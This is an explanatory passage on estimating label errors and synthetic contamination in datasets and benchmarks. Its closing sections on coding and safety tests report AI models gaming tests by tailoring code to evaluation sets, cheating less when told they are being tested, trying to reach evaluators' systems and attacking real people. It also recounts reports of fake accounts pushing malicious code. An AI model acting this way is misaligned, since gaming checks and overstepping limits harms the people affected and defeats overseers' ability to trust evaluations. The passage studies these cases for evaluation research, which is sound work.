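Many datasets have only one label per item, so there are no disagreements to study. Confident learning, a method that Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, uses a classifier as the second opinion:

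1. Split the dataset into parts. Train a classifier on all but one part and have it give the probability of each label for the items in the remaining part. Repeat until every item has probabilities from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives it on the items that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count an item as probably belonging to a label if its probability for that label reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, use the most probable label.
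4. Put the counts in a table, with the given label in the rows and the probable true label in the columns. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of items with that label.

The thresholds allow for a classifier that is generally surer of some labels than of others. For an invented set of 1,000 patient messages, the scaled table might look like this:

| Given label | Probably urgent | Probably not urgent | Total |
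|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Not urgent | 12 | 588 | 600 |

Dividing every cell by 1,000 gives the estimated joint distribution of given and true labels. The 20 and the 12 are the suspected errors, so the estimated error rate is 3.2%. The table also shows the direction of the errors, which a single rate does not show. In this set, 5% of the "urgent" labels look wrong, compared with 2% of the others.

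Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used the method on ten widely used test sets, including the image collection ImageNet, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. For this estimate, crowd workers checked the labels that the classifier had flagged and confirmed only about half of them as errors. The estimate is a minimum because nobody checked the items that the classifier had not flagged.

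Two audits from 2025 and 2026, described earlier, found higher rates of wrong labels, about 10.5% in RVL-CDIP and at least 27% in MedCalc-Bench. Those auditors examined particular datasets with different methods, so the figures don't show that labels in general have become worse since 2021.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends on an item's true label and not on its content. That is reasonable for misclicks but not for a chatbot's systematic mistakes. If a chatbot labeled every message that mentions "tightness" as "no chest pain", the classifier would learn the rule from some of those messages and apply it to the rest. Its predictions would then match the wrong labels, so the method would not count them as errors. Splitting the dataset doesn't help, because the same mistake is in every part.

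Confident learning is even less useful for hidden synthetic items, because it finds labels that conflict with an item's content. A well-disguised AI text labeled "human" looks like the other texts with that label, so the classifier accepts it.

### When content cannot reveal the rate

Statisticians call the general problem mixture-proportion estimation. If H is the distribution of authentic items, M the distribution of synthetic items and p the synthetic share, then

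observed distribution = (1 − p)H + pM

A curator who knows H and M can solve this for p as long as H and M differ. If they differ only slightly, the estimate is imprecise. In the earlier example of a phrase with frequencies of 45% and 55%, a one-point error in the observed frequency becomes a ten-point error in p.

Usually the curator knows H at best, from old or witnessed items. M is unknown because nobody can list the generators and instructions that contributors used. Many values of p will then fit the same data. The figures for "these" in the biomedical abstracts are an example:

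| AI-assisted share of abstracts | Share of AI-assisted abstracts that would have to contain "these" |
|---|---|
| 25.4% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

Each row gives the observed 50% if 33% of human abstracts contain the word. The observed rate rules out any share below about 25% but no higher share.

To get a single answer, statisticians add a condition called irreducibility, which requires that M is not a mixture that includes some of H. In practice, people must produce some kind of item that the generator almost never does. Suppose 40% of students' essays contain a spelling mistake and a chatbot's never do. If 36% of the essays in a collection contain one, then 36/40, or 90%, are authentic, and p is 10%.

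If contributors ask the chatbot to add spelling mistakes, the condition fails. When a fifth of the essays are synthetic and half as likely as students' essays to contain a mistake, the collection's rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%, which is also 36%. The curator would again calculate 10%, half the true share. Without irreducibility the method gives only a minimum:

p ≥ 1 − (frequency in the collection / frequency in authentic items)

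Holzwarth and colleagues get their bound by applying the same formula to papers that contain none of the listed words. They treat the bound as an estimate because they expect nearly all AI-assisted papers to contain at least one of those words, which is an irreducibility assumption.

A phrase that only chatbots use shows only the minimum share of synthetic items in a collection. If 3% of the items contain the phrase, at least 3% are synthetic, but the total could be 3% or 60%, depending on how often chatbots write it.

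In the extreme case, synthetic items have exactly the same distribution as authentic ones. Substituting H for M gives

(1 − p)H + pH = H

and p disappears. Every value from 0% to 100% fits equally well. A collection with no synthetic items and one with nothing else would look the same, and neither a better detector nor a million more items could tell them apart. The Rogan–Gladen formula breaks down here too, because any detector would flag both kinds of item equally often and the denominator would be zero. The total-variation bound discussed earlier makes it impossible to classify single items in this case, and here even the overall share is out of reach.

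Real generators haven't reached that point for most material, but researchers already limit their claims because they don't know M. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examines whether AI-written posts had kept up activity in some Reddit communities. The average detector score in those communities rose by 0.053 relative to comparison communities. That corresponds to 2.1% more machine-written posts if they came from GPT-4o, or 3.4% if they came from GLM-5.2. The researchers report only this difference between the groups and state that they cannot estimate the total share of machine-written posts.

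### What a verified subset adds

A verified subset consists of items whose origin somebody has established from evidence other than their content, such as records or witnesses. If a curator verifies 300 randomly chosen items and finds that 15 are synthetic, the estimated synthetic share is 5%, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 8.1%. This works even if synthetic and authentic items look identical.

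The same 300 items also give a rough estimate of how well a detector works on this collection. If the detector catches 12 of the 15 synthetic items, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. This evidence is compatible with both sensitivities in the first Rogan–Gladen example, 80% and 52%. A curator needs more confirmed synthetic items to get a more precise estimate.

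Some verified sets contain only authentic items. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* could measure false positives on essays submitted before ChatGPT. It could not measure false negatives in its own data because the researchers didn't know which later applicants had used AI. A curator who knows only a detector's specificity can calculate a minimum share of synthetic items, but not a maximum, by assuming perfect sensitivity. If the detector flags 5% of items and has a specificity of 99%, the minimum is 0.04/0.99, or about 4%.

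A random sample can also stop being random when some of its items can't be verified. Suppose a hospital phones the people named as the senders of 300 randomly chosen messages. Of the 200 who answer, four say they never wrote the message, which is 2%. An invented sender can't answer the phone, so the 100 unanswered calls probably include more fakes. If a fifth of them do, the true share is 24/300, or 8%. Without further assumptions, the hospital can conclude only that the share is between 1.3% and 34.7%. It would learn more by tracing some of the 100 through appointment records than by phoning another 300 people.

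Results from a verified subset also go out of date. A sample from March doesn't cover messages that arrive in November, when contributors may be using a generator that didn't exist then or may have changed their behavior after hearing about the checks. A set that keeps growing therefore needs a fresh random sample from each batch. If the budget allows only 300 checks a year, checking 25 items a month will reveal a large change sooner than checking 300 in January, though finding no synthetic items among a month's 25 is still consistent with a synthetic share of about 11%.

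## Labels that can be checked without knowing the origin

An evaluator can avoid much of this estimation by choosing questions whose answers anyone can check, such as the product of 17 and 24. Proofs, programs, measurements and forecasts can also be checked, so the same approach works for harder tasks. If a synthetic item gets into such a test undetected, its origin doesn't make its label wrong. Labels can still be wrong for other reasons, usually because the check doesn't match the question the evaluator meant to ask.

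### Proofs checked by a program

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It verifies that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. The evaluator only has to confirm that the proof has no gaps (Lean allows them, with a warning) and adds no assumptions of its own.

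Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Suppose a problem concerns a real number x strictly between 0 and 1, but the Lean translation mistakenly declares x an integer. No such integer exists, so any claim about x is true, and a model can prove the theorem in a few lines without doing the intended mathematics. Other mistakes make a true statement false. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, for example, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that is true on paper can be false in Lean. No model can prove it, and the evaluator may conclude that the problem is very hard.

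A program can catch some of these errors by looking for contradictions in the assumptions or by trying small numbers. For the rest, a mathematician who hasn't seen the original problem can translate the formal statement back into English for comparison. At ten minutes each, 500 problems would take about 83 hours.

### Programs run against tests

A programming test runs a model's code on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Weak tests can accept bad code. For example, if the task is to find the median of a list and every test list has an odd number of entries, a program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry will pass, although it is usually wrong for lists of even length. Tests can also reject good code, for instance by requiring an error message with wording that wasn't in the task. These two errors can nearly cancel in the pass rate. If 70% of the programs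 are correct, and the tests reject 5% of the correct ones and accept 10% of the wrong ones, the measured pass rate is 69.5%. An evaluator can estimate how often wrong programs pass by planting known bugs in a correct program and counting how many the tests miss. Running the tests on several independently written correct solutions gives an estimate of how often correct programs fail.

A model that looks for weak tests will more often pass them with wrong programs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task from the benchmark TerminalBench 4.0 that had known flaws, with the target score raised to make it hard to reach. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the function the test measured and tailored its code to the evaluation set.

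A configuration mistake can also make a task unsolvable, as happened in a hacking evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model kept trying to cheat, and it set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. Failure on that task doesn't measure a model's hacking ability. Running a known solution before the evaluation starts would expose most such faults.

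### Measurements and forecasts

For questions about the physical world, an instrument can supply the label. A test might ask models to predict the melting points of new compounds, which a laboratory then measures. The melting point doesn't depend on who wrote the question, but an impure sample, swapped vials or a badly calibrated thermometer can give a wrong reading. If predictions must be within 1 °C of the measurement to count as correct, and the thermometer reads 0.8 °C too high, a prediction 0.3 °C below the true value will miss by 1.1 °C and be marked wrong.

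Measuring a substance with a known melting point first would reveal a faulty thermometer, but it wouldn't reveal that a technician had made up the readings. The laboratory's records therefore still need evidence of origin, which a second laboratory could provide by repeating a random tenth of the measurements.

A forecasting test asks about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. A common measure is the Brier score:

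Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The weak point is usually the wording of the question. If a question asks whether a company will release a product by June, and the company gives it to 50 customers in May, people can disagree about the answer. Before the outcome is known, the evaluator should set the rules for answering the question and choose a reliable source to decide it. With an unreliable source, a generated news story could lead to the wrong label.

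It also takes many forecasting questions to tell good systems apart. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. A system that always forecasts 70% will beat one that always forecasts 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score. That difference reaches twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions. Ten questions about the same election are not independent, so they don't count as ten toward that total.

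### Building a test from declared synthetic items

Some tests need synthetic items, and then the safest course is for the curator to generate them. The steps are:

1. Start with authentic items that have independent evidence of origin, such as a dated archive copy.
2. Generate a synthetic counterpart for each one, and record the model, version and instructions.
3. Apply the same edits to both. If a program shortens or proofreads the synthetic items, it should do the same to the authentic ones.
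4. Keep all versions of an item, and all items from the same event or source, in the same part of the data, so that a detector isn't tested on events it trained on.
5. Check whether a simple program can tell the two groups apart from superficial features such as length and punctuation.

The third and fifth steps guard against the problem in DetectRL, where a detector learned to recognize a chatbot's stock openings.

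CrisisFake, which Zhou and Zhan released in September 2026, shows how hard the third step is. They took 3,000 posts about nine disasters between 2012 and 2017 from an existing research collection. The disasters predate capable text generators, though some of the posts could still be automated news headlines. Zhou and Zhan made three more versions of each post, for 12,000 texts in all. To keep the AI versions from copying the human wording, they reduced each post to a card of facts, such as the place and the number of deaths, and had a model write a new post from the card.

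| Version | Label | How it was made | Has a user mention | Has a stray "RT" | Has an em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Human | Copied from the collection | 42.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Proofread | Human | A model corrected spelling, grammar and punctuation | 43.0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Factual | AI | A fine-tuned model wrote it from the fact card | 6.1% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| Emotional | AI | A model added fear, sadness, anger or hope to the factual version | 6.1% | 10.8% | 21.3% |

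The last three columns contain clues that have little to do with authorship. For example, cleaning removed invented user names from the AI posts but left the retweet marker "RT" that came before them.

Ready-made detectors did no better than guessing. Across 14 combinations of detection method and language model, AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, and OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, reached 0.521. Zhou and Zhan then retrained OSM-Det's final layer on posts about other disasters, which raised its AUROC to 0.817.

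Much of that improvement came from the superficial clues. The retrained detector scored 0.733 at distinguishing original human posts from factual AI posts, while a simple classifier using only seven features, such as word count and the stray "RT", scored 0.784. When the researchers removed the clues they had identified and retrained the detector, its score on those posts fell to 0.594, a loss of about 60% of its advantage over guessing.

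Zhou and Zhan set each detector's threshold on one group of disasters so that it flagged at most 5% of human posts. On new disasters, the detectors flagged between 1.4% and 6.7% of human posts. Mixing posts from the same disasters into both groups would probably have hidden this variation.

Zhou and Zhan used a model to proofread the human posts and to make the AI posts emotional, but they included no emotional human posts or proofread AI posts. A detector that reacts to emotional language could therefore appear to detect authorship. Adding the two missing versions would fix this but would require 6,000 more texts. It would also be unclear whether a human post that a model has made emotional is still human, so it might be better to have people add the emotion on both sides.

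Even when the origin of every item is known, some items can't be classified from their text. In 7% of the sets, or about 210, the proofread human post and the factual AI post are identical. Both labels are correct, but no detector given only the text can get both right.

Checking the texts takes more work than generating them. In the first version of CrisisFake, 43.3% of the original human posts began with a leaked data field, such as the type of disaster, and reviewers flagged 321 seriously poor factual AI posts. Reading all 18,000 texts once, including the separate set for training and calibration, would take 150 hours at half a minute each.

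The same approach works for other media. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pairs real crisis videos with AI-generated ones.

### Valid questions can be too easy

A test made of generated items may measure a skill less well than one that people wrote, even when every label is right. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) recreate parts of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Both also include versions of passages or questions with small edits that can change the answer.

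GPT-4 Turbo did badly with the instructions written for human workers, so the researchers broke the task into steps and added automatic filters. One researcher then judged 72.8% of the new CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the new DROP questions valid. Validity was high for simple edits, such as rewording a negation, but low for edits that added a reasoning step to a DROP question.

Sixteen language researchers, who did not know which questions were generated, rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written originals. They also often preferred the generated edits, apparently because these were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

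But the generated questions were easier. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the answer's words match those of the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
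| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, the five models rank in the same order on both versions. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last place to first. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage, Llama falls from first (51.2%) to last (36.4%). These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 43 or 44 sets of passages, so chance alone could easily shift a score by seven points, and I would not rely much on the exact order.

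The size of the DROP gap is also uncertain. On a larger set of human-written DROP questions, o3-mini scored 84.3, which would reduce its gap from 16.6 points to 6.6. But the human questions had been public for years, so leakage may have raised the models' scores on them.

GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and a current model would probably write more valid and harder questions. An evaluator would still have to measure difficulty separately, because the validity ratings did not reveal how easy the questions were. Measuring difficulty costs money even when the questions are almost free. Gill and colleagues paid $256 for the validity comparison and $1,744 for 1,242 human answers. With three answers per question, the human answers cost a little over $4 per question.

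### Safety tests that a model recognizes

Many safety tests are openly and entirely synthetic. For example, an evaluator invents a company, gives an AI agent a job there and leaves a password that the agent can find but isn't allowed to use. The log shows whether the agent used the password, so the label is certain. But the evaluator wants to know what the agent would do in a real company, and the agent may act differently if it recognizes the test.

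Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by AISI on 2 December 2026, covers its tests of models before release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated, and even that belief would not prove that it behaved differently.

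Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, and in 96% of all test runs it considers whether it is being tested. If considering this doesn't change its behavior, 1% is a fair estimate for similar situations in real use. But if all the misbehavior came from the other 4% of runs, the rate in those runs would be 25%. The evaluator can identify those runs only if the model writes its suspicions down.

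Researchers can sometimes look inside a model for suspicions of being tested that it doesn't write down. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the models' behavior, or in which direction.

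An experiment can measure how a model's behavior changes when it is told that it is being tested. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of one artificial environment, so the size of the drop may not apply elsewhere.

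Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line also mentioned what the benchmark measured.

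An improvement from one model to the next is therefore hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

A model's belief that it is in a test doesn't excuse its behavior, because the belief can be wrong. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such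 behavior as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic, vary what they tell the model, and compare the results with records of real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers search for bad behavior.

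### Questions that still depend on origin

However an evaluation is redesigned, origin still matters for questions about people, such as human preferences and human baselines. Simulated people are a poor substitute when the question is how real ones react. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could conduct an influence campaign, and a version of the model without the usual refusals scored in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test measured the effect on simulated targets rather than human ones.

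Tests of whether a detector can recognize authentic media by definition require knowing each item's origin. Including items declared synthetic establishes the origin of those items only, so the authentic items still need independent evidence of theirs.

Constructed items may also differ from what people encounter. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes this difference in fact-checking, where researchers have made false items by putting real pictures in the wrong context or changing names in captions. Collections of claims that fact-checkers have investigated are more realistic, but they are small and consist mostly of false claims. One of them, AVerImaTeC, has only 17 claims that the evidence supports.

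A constructed test also can't show how common synthetic items are in the world, because the curator chooses the proportions. Half of CrisisFake's texts are labeled "AI" because Zhou and Zhan made two AI versions and kept two human ones. Measuring the share of AI texts among real disaster posts would require a verified random sample from the platform.
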